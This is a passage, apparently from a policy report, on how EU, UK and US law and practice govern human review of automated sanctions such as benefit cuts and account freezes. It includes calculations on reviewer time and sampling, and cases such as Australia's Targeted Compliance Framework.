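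An organisation may still automate the whole decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. People rarely agree to a sanction, so public authorities depend mostly on legal authorisation. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows fully automatic decisions where another legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. With such a provision, an authority could automatically recover an overpayment if the statute fully determines the amount, but could not automatically set a fine whose size an official may choose.

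Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so a signature alone is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Uber had to show that its reviewers' work was real, and the fact that it had reviewers was not enough to show this.

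### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a different way of avoiding Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

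The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank would have to account for the decision without being able to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

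The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. In sanctions screening, by contrast, most alerts are false, so a bank whose staff clear them does not draw strongly on the matching score. A benefits office that imposes a penalty in nearly every case its software flags is much closer to SCHUFA's clients. But the judgment concerned contracts and a score from a separate company, so it applies only by analogy to an office that scores its own claimants. The judgment also set no percentage for "strongly" and did not explain how to tell careful agreement with an accurate system from approval without reading the case.

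In February 2025 the court ruled that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

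For a claimant accused of hiding earnings, an explanation of that kind could show that the penalty depended on the month in which her employer reported a payment. Knowing how the software responds to facts would be useful for an appeal, but she still would not know whether the official who confirmed the penalty would have noticed the mistake.

### The UK's new Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with four new articles from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Article 22A explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

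The UK reform changed the consequences of the test more than the test itself. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO describes the reform as a move from prohibition to safeguards. A British organisation may now generally let software alone make significant decisions, provided that it informs the person affected, lets her make representations, provides human intervention on request and allows her to contest the result. In the EU, such a decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

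Two restrictions remain, and both affect sanctions. The first concerns sensitive data such as health records. A benefits office that uses medical information to stop a disability benefit needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. The second applies to organisations that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes Parliament has approved in advance, including the prevention of crime. A bank that justifies its fraud checks this way may not freeze a customer's account by software alone. This restriction does not apply to a bank that processes the data because sanctions law obliges it to.

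Under the new system, a claimant whose case nobody meaningfully reviewed has the right to have a person look at it after the decision. She has no such right under these articles if the case was meaningfully reviewed, though she may still have an ordinary appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* therefore distinguishes human *involvement* before the decision from human *intervention* after it. An organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will also fail to offer intervention, so the claimant gets neither.

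Many organisations have to make this judgement. The ICO's impact assessment cites a 2024 Bank of England survey which found that 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, though only 2% of such uses were fully autonomous. For the rest, the applicable rules depend on what the people involved actually do.

Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State to declare, in regulations that Parliament must approve, that human involvement is or is not meaningful in specified cases. Those regulations could rule out reviews lasting a few seconds or accept them as meaningful.

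The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who approved every decision without reading it would satisfy that test, because she could have refused. The stricter wording for everyone else suggests that Parliament wanted more from them than giving a reviewer the chance to intervene.

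### What counts as meaningful involvement

The fullest current list of criteria is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance that the regulator published on 31 March 2026. A person who is meaningfully involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
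- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before anyone makes a decision about a particular claimant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, allow designers and legislators to supply the human part of meaningful control. A well-designed system without reviewers could meet their definition and still make decisions that are solely automated in law.

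The criteria give sensible results for the three reviewers in the hypothetical benefits office. The agreeing reviewer, who studies each file, meets all the criteria. The blocked reviewer fails because that reviewer cannot change anything. The random reviewer fails the last criterion because he ignores the data.

A reviewer at a bank has to judge whether a customer is a designated person, and she needs authority to disagree with the software on that question. Once she knows that the customer is designated, sanctions law leaves her no discretion, so she may not release the money out of sympathy.

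The timing rule, which may cause banks more trouble, requires the reviewer to be involved before the organisation applies the decision and while she can still change it. Screening software often holds a payment before any reviewer sees the alert. A ten-minute hold is unlikely to affect the customer significantly, but a week-long hold when his rent is due may itself be a significant decision made without human involvement, however carefully the reviewer then works. The ICO gives automatically freezing an account over possible fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. It warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that organisations that misidentify the decision are more likely to misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point.

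The draft guidance does not treat every automated output as a "decision". For example, a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others only applies a choice that a person made earlier. By that reasoning, software that adds a set fine to every late tax return might fall outside the articles, even though the ICO lists fines among decisions with legal effects. Software that infers hidden income by comparing two databases would more probably be covered, because it evaluates personal information. This boundary is troubling because a crude rule can harm as many people as a sophisticated model.

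One of the ICO's examples also sets a low standard for review. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but does not describe the review, so the example would cover a manager who only glanced at the total as well as one who asked whether the clock was broken.

The ICO had not published the final guidance by mid-November 2026, so organisations still had to work from the new law and a draft interpretation of it. The ICO's consultation (2026) closed on 29 May, and its *Technology* page lists publication for "Winter 2026". On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including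 profiling* (2026).

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation that spring. The guidance groups the requirements under people, technology, process and governance. The requirements for people largely match the ICO's criteria, including the reviewer's competence and authority to depart from the system's output. Technology covers how the interface presents a result, process covers when the reviewer sees it and how much time she has, and governance covers who in the organisation is responsible for making sure the human intervention works.

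The difference matters when a review goes wrong. Suppose an official confirms a false recommendation because her screen shows a red warning in large type, while the claimant's explanation is three clicks away. Under the ICO's list, the obvious finding is that she failed to take the relevant data into account. Under the Dutch headings, an inspector would look at the screen's design and then at whoever commissioned it, which makes the official less likely to become a moral crumple zone. The ICO's list is more useful for deciding whether a single decision was solely automated. An organisation setting up a review team would do well to use both.

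### Bank customers under the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

EU banks will have a more specific duty from 10 July 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), usually called the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, begins to apply to them. Article 76(5) allows banks and other covered businesses to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions. The system may process only data that the business obtained through its customer checks, certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention", and the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. The third condition does not apply to reports of suspicious transactions. The regulation entered into force in 2024 and will apply to football agents and clubs from 2029.

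The decisions that need human intervention are those to:

- enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction;
- increase or decrease the level of checks on a customer.

Freezing an account and blocking a payment are not on the list, but they may fall under one of its headings, depending on what the bank does. The European Union defines a business relationship as a professional or commercial relationship with an element of repetition or duration, such as a bank account. In ordinary anti-money-laundering usage, an occasional transaction is one outside such a relationship. Article 76(5) therefore applies if a bank refuses to send money for a stranger who walks in with cash. If the bank blocks an account holder's transfer, the refusal does not concern an occasional transaction, and the account stays open.

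A freeze also leaves the relationship in place, at least formally, since the bank still holds the customer's money and may still send him statements. Separate EU sanctions regulations require the freeze, and the bank has no choice if the customer is a designated person. The most natural reading is therefore that Article 76(5) does not require a reviewer for the freeze itself, but does require one if the bank closes the account or applies stricter checks to the customer because of the same alert.

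A lawyer for the customer could argue the opposite, that a bank hardly "maintains" a relationship with a customer who can't use his account for months, and that it would be strange for the law to require more care over refusing a new customer than over freezing an existing one's savings. This argument has some force, but it requires a broad reading of a list that legislators wrote in fairly specific terms. An individual whose account is frozen by mistake has a better argument under GDPR Article 22, since the freeze plainly affects him significantly. Article 22 does not protect companies, so the narrow wording of Article 76(5) matters more to them. Article 76(5) refers simply to "a customer", which on its face includes companies.

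The article does not define "meaningful human intervention" or specify when it must happen. In data protection law, "intervention" often means a review after the decision, at the person's request. This article makes the decision "subject to" intervention whether or not the customer asks, and the purpose is "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". A review that never corrects an inaccurate decision would not serve that purpose. A supervisor therefore has a better reason to look at results than if the article required only human involvement, though the article sets no level of accuracy.

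Another provision, Article 75, covers partnerships in which banks and authorities share information about suspicious customers. The partners may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it was under "adequate human oversight". The article does not define "adequate" either, even though one bank's poorly checked output could affect how several others treat the same person.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

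The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Under the Act, unlike under data protection law, an organisation gains nothing by claiming that a person takes the decisions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because having a person involved does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

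Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, intervene or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A supplier can build some of the oversight measures into the system, such as a refusal button and a display of the underlying records, and leave others to the organisation that uses it.

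Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If a reviewer at a benefits office had no option to reject a recommendation, both the supplier's design and the authority the office gave her would therefore be inadequate.

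Point 5(a) of Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This covers software that recommends a benefit cut or the recovery of a debt. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a separate section to point 5(a). It is less certain whether choosing which claims an official should examine counts as assessing eligibility. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a preparatory task, but never those that profile people, as fraud-scoring models usually do.

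Several neighbouring uses are outside the list:

- **Financial fraud.** Point 5(b), on creditworthiness, makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Point 5(a) has no such exception for benefit fraud.
- **Tax and customs.** The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category.
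- **Money laundering.** The same recital excludes financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive banks' suspicion reports, when they analyse information under anti-money-laundering law.
- **Sanctions screening by banks.** No entry in Annex III mentions it. Matching a customer against a list does not assess his creditworthiness, and a bank does not ordinarily act for the police when it screens its own customers.

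Point 5(a) is also limited to benefits and does not cover fines. If an office reclaims an overpayment and adds a penalty, the recovery falls within the wording, but the penalty alone might not. One system may well recommend both, in which case the Act would cover it. A tax office that uses a similar model to fine people has no equivalent duty, although an error could cost the person fined just as much.

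Legislators have also postponed these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before most high-risk duties were due to start. For stand-alone systems such as those that assess benefits, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Older systems that public authorities use generally have until 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brings them under the Act earlier. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* gives the same 2030 date. So an authority that installs a fraud model in 2026 and leaves it largely unchanged could use it for almost four years before Articles 14 and 26 apply, though the GDPR applies in the meantime.

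### High-impact AI in the US government

The US has no general federal counterpart to GDPR Article 22. The main rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They concern "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. A system can meet this definition even if an official approves each decision, because its output may still be a principal basis for the decision.

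Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to such systems. They must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, but the agency's chief AI officer may waive individual practices with a written justification.

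The memorandum combines testing with oversight more directly than the data protection rules do. But the testing it requires is of the AI's performance, and it sets no minimum for how many of the AI's errors a reviewer must catch. It also does not bind banks or, generally, the state agencies that run unemployment insurance. OFAC's advice to banks on checking alerts does not give customers a general right to meaningful human review before a bank blocks their money.

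### Duties by type of sanction

The same error can therefore lead to very different duties, depending on who makes it and where. The table lists the main duties for a decision about an individual.

| Sanction or related measure | Human role that the law requires | Applies from | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account freeze or blocked payment, EU | Meaningful involvement, unless a GDPR exception applies; Article 76(5) probably does not cover it | 2018 | None specified |
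| Refusing or dropping a bank customer, EU | Meaningful human intervention under Article 76(5) | 10 July 2027 | "Accuracy and appropriateness", with no threshold |
| Benefit cut or recovery, EU | GDPR Article 22; competent, trained overseers with authority under the AI Act | 2018; 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for many older public systems | None specified for the reviewer |
| Tax penalty, EU | GDPR Article 22 and national law; generally no high-risk duties under the AI Act | 2018 | None specified |
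| Significant freeze, benefit cut or fine, UK | Meaningful involvement beforehand, or safeguards including human intervention on request; stricter rules for some data and purposes | 5 February 2026 | None specified |
| Federal benefit decision based mainly on AI, US | Suitable human oversight, operator training and a route to appeal | April 2026 | None specified for the reviewer |
| Blocked account at a bank, US | No general duty to provide a meaningful reviewer | Not applicable | None specified |

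Most of these rules set conditions for a review, such as authority, training and timing, but don't say how well the reviewer must perform. Suppose an office meets every condition, but its officials reject only 5 of 50 wrong recommendations. Their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they reject, is 10%. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum above that. The AI Act requires suppliers to declare the accuracy of a high-risk system, but it doesn't require anyone to declare how accurate its human reviewers are.

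Legislators had some reason to set conditions for the review and not a minimum catch rate. The catch rate depends on how hard the errors are to spot, so a single minimum would be too strict for some offices and trivial for others. An office also cannot calculate the rate from its ordinary records unless it knows which recommendations were wrong, which is what it relies on the reviewer to find out.

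## Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight

An organisation that wants a person to control its sanctions has to decide what happens when that person does nothing. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a sanction takes effect only after a person approves it. If a benefits office works this way and a file sits on an official's desk over a holiday, the claimant's payments continue. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the software cuts the payment and sends the letter while a supervisor watches and can step in, so the claimant is penalised even if the supervisor never opens the file.

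Baum and Laux compare a person who must approve each decision to a gate, and a supervisor to a switch, because she can redirect a process that runs without her. They regard the two roles as different in kind, whereas a well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens places them one step apart. At level 5 of that scale, the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the official goes home sick, the claimant keeps her benefit at level 5 and loses it at level 6. The two levels can still feel much the same to a busy official, who may see the same files and buttons at both.

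Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight both differ from an appeal, which starts only after the decision and usually only if the person affected asks for it. They also differ from authority over the system itself. A minister who can scrap a fraud model has more power than any reviewer, but she uses it on thousands of cases at once and probably never examines an individual case.

Whether a person can still act before the decision takes effect matters more than how long she takes. If an office sends its penalty letters on Fridays, a supervisor who reviews the list on Thursday can stop a letter, while reviewing it the following Monday only lets her improve the next week's letters.

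### One system, several defaults

A single system can combine human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. For example, a bank's software might close an alert by itself when the passport numbers differ (human-on-the-loop), hold the payment on every other alert, and freeze an account only after a reviewer approves (human-in-the-loop).

Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which decision is being considered. A payment hold resembles approval because the payment waits for a reviewer, but the customer is already restricted and remains so until the reviewer acts. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route around traffic.

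Each default lets different errors through:

| Step | If nobody acts | Error that can pass unseen | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software closes an alert | The payment goes ahead | A designated person gets the money | Almost nobody |
| Software holds a payment | The customer waits | A long delay for an innocent customer | The customer |
| A reviewer must approve a freeze | No freeze, though the hold may continue | A wrong freeze that the reviewer approved unread | The customer |
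| A benefit cut takes effect after 14 days unless an official stops it | The claimant loses money | A wrong cut in a file that nobody opened | The claimant, if she understands the letter |

Wrongly closed alerts are the hardest of these errors to find because the people who benefit have no reason to complain, while customers with frozen accounts do. A bank that learns about its mistakes from complaints will therefore hear almost entirely about false alerts, and may respond by letting the software close more alerts.

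### Two minutes per alert

Staff time limits how long reviewers can spend on each approval. Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts in a week, and the bank has ten reviewers who each work five seven-hour days. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours on *A* alerts, they have 3,600*RH*/*A* seconds per alert. Here that is 3,600 × 10 × 35 / 10,000 = 126 seconds, and each reviewer must review 200 alerts a day without breaks.

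Most alerts will get less than that. If 5% of them take 20 minutes each, perhaps because the reviewer has to ask for a birth certificate, those 500 alerts use up 167 of the team's 350 hours, leaving about 70 seconds for each of the other 9,500. To give every alert ten minutes, the bank would need 48 reviewers.

Whether two minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer has to decide. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that an operator can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. By the same reasoning, two minutes may well be enough to see that two dates of birth differ, but it is far too little to find out why a claimant's earnings don't match her employer's report.

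### What a small sample can find

A bank that can't afford 48 reviewers may let software close the alerts and have people check a sample. The EDPS accepts that this is often the practical choice when volumes are high, but warns that reviewers then check decisions only after they have taken effect, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 automatic closures are wrong and that a supervisor checks a random sample of 200 (2%) of the closures. Each wrong closure has a 98% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the supervisor recognises only half of the wrong closures she sees, her chance of finding any falls below 10%. She would need to check about 2,600 closures to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one.

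A clean sample is not very reassuring either. If all 200 sampled closures are correct, the supervisor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of all closures are wrong, which still allows for nearly 150 in 10,000. Repeating the check every week helps slowly. After ten weeks, the chance of having drawn at least one wrong closure rises to 87%, but by then the software has made 100 of them and the supervisor has drawn two on average.

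Sampling lets reviewers examine each alert in more depth. The ten reviewers who had two minutes for each of 10,000 alerts could spend an hour and three quarters on each of 200, which is long enough to request documents and trace a mistake to the rule that caused it.

The supervisor can also choose her cases better. The EDPS recommends checking more decisions where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. If eight of the ten wrong closures were among the 1,000 alerts that came closest to needing human review, putting all 200 checks there would raise the chance of including at least one to 83%. But she would have to know where the errors cluster, and she would have no chance of finding the other two, so she should keep part of the sample random.

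### What supervision needs in order to work

A supervisor controls a running system only if she learns that something is wrong, has time to act before harm occurs, can stop the system, and can undo what it has already done.

A small random sample of cases is an unreliable way to detect problems, so the overseer needs other signals. Automated systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle, and even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless somebody has built a way to hand the case over. The EDPS lists relying on software to report its own difficulties among the flawed assumptions that organisations make about oversight. It would want software that checks welfare eligibility to alert an official when income records conflict with declared income. Baum and colleagues would set such triggers before an AI agent starts work, for instance as uncertainty thresholds. Some signals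 have to come from outside the software, such as a cluster of complaints about one employer's pay reports.

The time available for human review varies widely between sanctions. Once a payment reaches a designated person, the bank will struggle to get it back. If the transfer takes seconds, no reviewer can approve it beforehand, so the software has to hold it until a person decides whether to release it. A benefit cut can wait for review, because if the claimant did hide her earnings, a fortnight's delay means some further overpayment, which the office can add to her debt. An immediate cut may leave a claimant who hid nothing unable to pay her rent.

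A rough calculation can help decide whether the default should be to act on an alert before someone reviews it. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are true, *M* the harm of not acting on a true alert until it is reviewed, and *W* the harm of acting on a false alert before review. Acting at once is worthwhile if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, assuming the review is correct. If one alert in 205 is true, as in the earlier banking example, holding payments makes sense only if releasing a designated person's payment does more than 204 times as much harm as delaying an innocent customer's. That is plausible if the delay lasts an hour, but much less so if it lasts three weeks. Sanctions law gives the bank little choice about holding the payment, but the bank can set a deadline for reviewing the hold.

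In the benefits example, where 84% of alerts were correct, an immediate cut is worthwhile if *M* exceeds about a fifth of *W*. This threshold is much lower, but *M* is small when the office can recover the money later, so waiting will usually still be better.

Human reviewers must be able to stop or override the system in practice as well as on paper. According to the EDPS, Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

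When a supervisor switches off a faulty closure rule, thousands of extra alerts go to reviewers who may already have only two minutes for each. Unless the bank has planned for the extra work, she will be tempted to leave the rule running.

To undo past decisions, the organisation needs a record of which version of which rule decided each case. Otherwise a supervisor who discovers one wrong closure can't quickly find others made under the same rule. Even with that record, some harm is permanent, such as an eviction that repaying the benefit can't reverse.

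Supervisors also have to stay interested in the work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors read anonymised chat logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition and didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer wanted to establish the feedback's quality first and used it to update the assistant only once.

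Faas and colleagues then added a filter and a sharing feature to the tutors' screen. The filter let tutors concentrate on particular conversations, which made the task more stimulating, and the sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted whether they mattered, and Faas and colleagues concluded that interface design cannot make up for this. The study is weak evidence about bank staff because it covered eight tutors at one university, whose work did not affect anyone's savings. Still, a bank could easily create the same problem if its supervisors report bad closures and never hear whether anyone changed the rule.

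### The screen as part of the control

The design of the review screen influences how a reviewer exercises control. If the cursor already rests on "confirm", she can agree with one keystroke but needs several to disagree. The EDPS warns that even the colours in which a screen displays a decision can lead an operator to accept it hastily. A default can also move an office from approval to supervision without any change in job descriptions, for example if the software treats every case still open at midnight as confirmed.

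Seeing the system's score first can also anchor a reviewer's judgement. The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether operators would do better to judge a case first and see the system's assessment only on request or after recording their own.

Designers can also make rejecting an AI system's recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

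The Home Office told the ICO that the tool applies rules to recommend which action staff might consider next, leaving them more time for casework. If so, accepting a recommendation might commit an official to little more than opening a file. But the training materials that Privacy International saw refer to recommendations about deportations and bail conditions, and the Home Office refused to specify which decisions the tool covers. Privacy International, a critic of the system, argues that the design pushes officials towards acceptance. Its evidence shows that accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting one, but it gives no acceptance rates, so it does not show how much this changes decisions.

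The effect could be considerable when time is short. Suppose an official handles 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. If she rejects 20, the explanations take an hour and leave her an average of 108 seconds to read each case, compared with 126 seconds if she rejects none.

Asking staff to explain their disagreements helps the office find out why its software goes wrong. The office could instead ask for a short reason whether staff agree or disagree with the software, such as which record settled the matter. Staff may start pasting in stock phrases, but agreeing would no longer be the quicker option.

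### When the reviewer reads only a summary

Language-model agents select the facts a reviewer sees, a problem that a better screen only partly solves. A reviewer who has 126 seconds for a case and reads 240 words a minute can read about 500 words. If the agent's summary is that long, she has no time left for the records behind it. She is still in the loop, since no freeze takes effect without her. But nobody approved which facts the agent selected, and she cannot notice a document that it left out.

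The agent therefore needs supervision even though a reviewer must approve each freeze. Giving the same reviewer both jobs is awkward because, as Baum and Laux observe, a person who must act for a process to continue is part of that process, which may compromise the distance she needs to oversee it. They suggest that someone independent review patterns across cases, and that the system flag where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A bank could also use ordinary software to copy birth dates and passport numbers from the original records to the top of the screen, and have a separate team rebuild a few cases each week from the full files.

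A more familiar remedy is to require a second signature. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". One person can check another's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing what the other decided, so that neither influences the other. If each catches half of the wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch three quarters. But if both read the same summary and it omits the decisive fact, both will probably miss the error. With the same ten reviewers, reading every alert twice would also leave only 63 seconds per reading.

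### Which arrangement is stronger

Someone facing a penalty has reason to prefer that a human approve each decision, because a person then reviews her case before any harm occurs and may notice something that no database contains. The EDPS also considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, since an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

Baum and Laux argue that well-implemented supervision may protect people better than the approval that GDPR Article 22 seems to require. They read the wording of Article 22 as requiring a person to be present, which a routine signature can satisfy, and the AI Act as requiring the overseer to be effective. The two laws differ less in practice, because European regulators already refuse to accept a bare signature. Baum and Laux's argument also compares well-implemented supervision with poorly implemented approval.

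In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Baum and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control. The more an organisation automates, the less a supervisor can monitor without defeating the purpose of automation, so she becomes more useful in planning beforehand and learning afterwards.

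Whether case-by-case review or supervisory sampling prevents more wrong penalties depends largely on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 penalties recommended each month are wrong. Officials who review every case and catch 10% of the errors will stop five wrong penalties a month. A supervisor who checks 20 cases at random has nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one wrong penalty. If she traces it to a faulty payroll import that caused 40 of the 50 errors, she can prevent 40 wrong penalties a month by having the import fixed. If the 50 errors have 50 different causes, she will find about one a month and fix little else.

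Benefit cuts can be wrong in individual cases and in patterns across cases, so they need an official who decides each case and someone else who looks for patterns. The ICO's rejection of spot checks also supports having an official decide each case. Supervision alone is better suited to closing bank alerts, because there are many of them, the records often settle the question, and a wrong closure doesn't take an innocent customer's money. The bank still has to look for wrong closures itself, since nobody will complain about them.

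### Full automation with good appeals

If officials approve nearly everything unread, an agency might do better to automate the decision openly and spend the officials' salaries on appeals. Claimants would at least know that no person had considered their case, and in the UK they would also gain the right to human intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants organisations to presume that a process is automated when operators rely heavily on recommendations, but its remedy is to make human oversight effective, not simply to remove the operators.

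Let *c* be the reviewers' catch rate, *a* the share of wrongly penalised people who appeal, and *w* the share of those appeals that succeed. Appeals correct more wrong penalties than approval would have prevented if *aw* > *c*. If one in five people appeals and nine in ten of them win, appeals correct 18% of wrong penalties. That is more than reviewers would prevent if they caught 10% of errors, but far fewer than if they caught half. At that rate, 7,790 of 9,500 wrong penalties would stand.

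This comparison overstates the value of appeals, because it treats a penalty reversed after six months as no worse than one that was never imposed. It also ignores differences in who appeals, since claimants who are ill or read the language poorly may need help most and be least likely to ask for it.

The case for automation is strongest when the penalty is small, the records fully determine it, as with a set fine for a late tax return, and an appeal suspends it until a human has ruled on it. The person fined can then halt the penalty herself by appealing. If she doesn't respond, it takes effect, so the agency still has to find out whether she accepted the fine or the letter went to an old address.

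## Four enforcement systems in which human control failed

Two Australian welfare schemes and an unemployment insurance system in Michigan penalised large numbers of people unlawfully or without good grounds. A British bank made the opposite error by letting a designated person use an account for more than two weeks. Human control failed in different ways across the four cases.

The three public systems ran largely on rules that people had written, not on models learned from data. But most of the failures concerned who could act, when, and with what information, so an agency could repeat them with a learned model.

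### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, penalises job seekers who don't complete the tasks required for their unemployment payments, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Another agency, Services Australia, makes the payments and imposes the penalties. Private companies under contract to DEWR, called providers, set most job seekers' tasks and report failures to complete them. A job seeker who collects five demerits enters the "Penalty Zone" if two reviews find them capable of doing the tasks. The next failure costs them one week's payment, and the one after that costs two weeks'. A third ends the payment, and the job seeker has to wait four weeks and apply again. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework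 Statement of Assurance* (2025), the framework's IT system relies on providers' reports, "programmatic rules" and decisions that the system itself triggers.

An official at Services Australia is supposed to investigate before anyone in the Penalty Zone loses money. Until April 2022, the official had to decide only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. After a third failure without one, the law required the government to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, and from 8 April 2022 the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the circumstances. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

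Neither agency changed the software or the officials' procedures. When an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the system immediately cancelled the payment, just as it had under the old law. The officials never considered the new discretion, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). An official who thought a cancellation too harsh could have prevented it only by recording an excuse she didn't believe.

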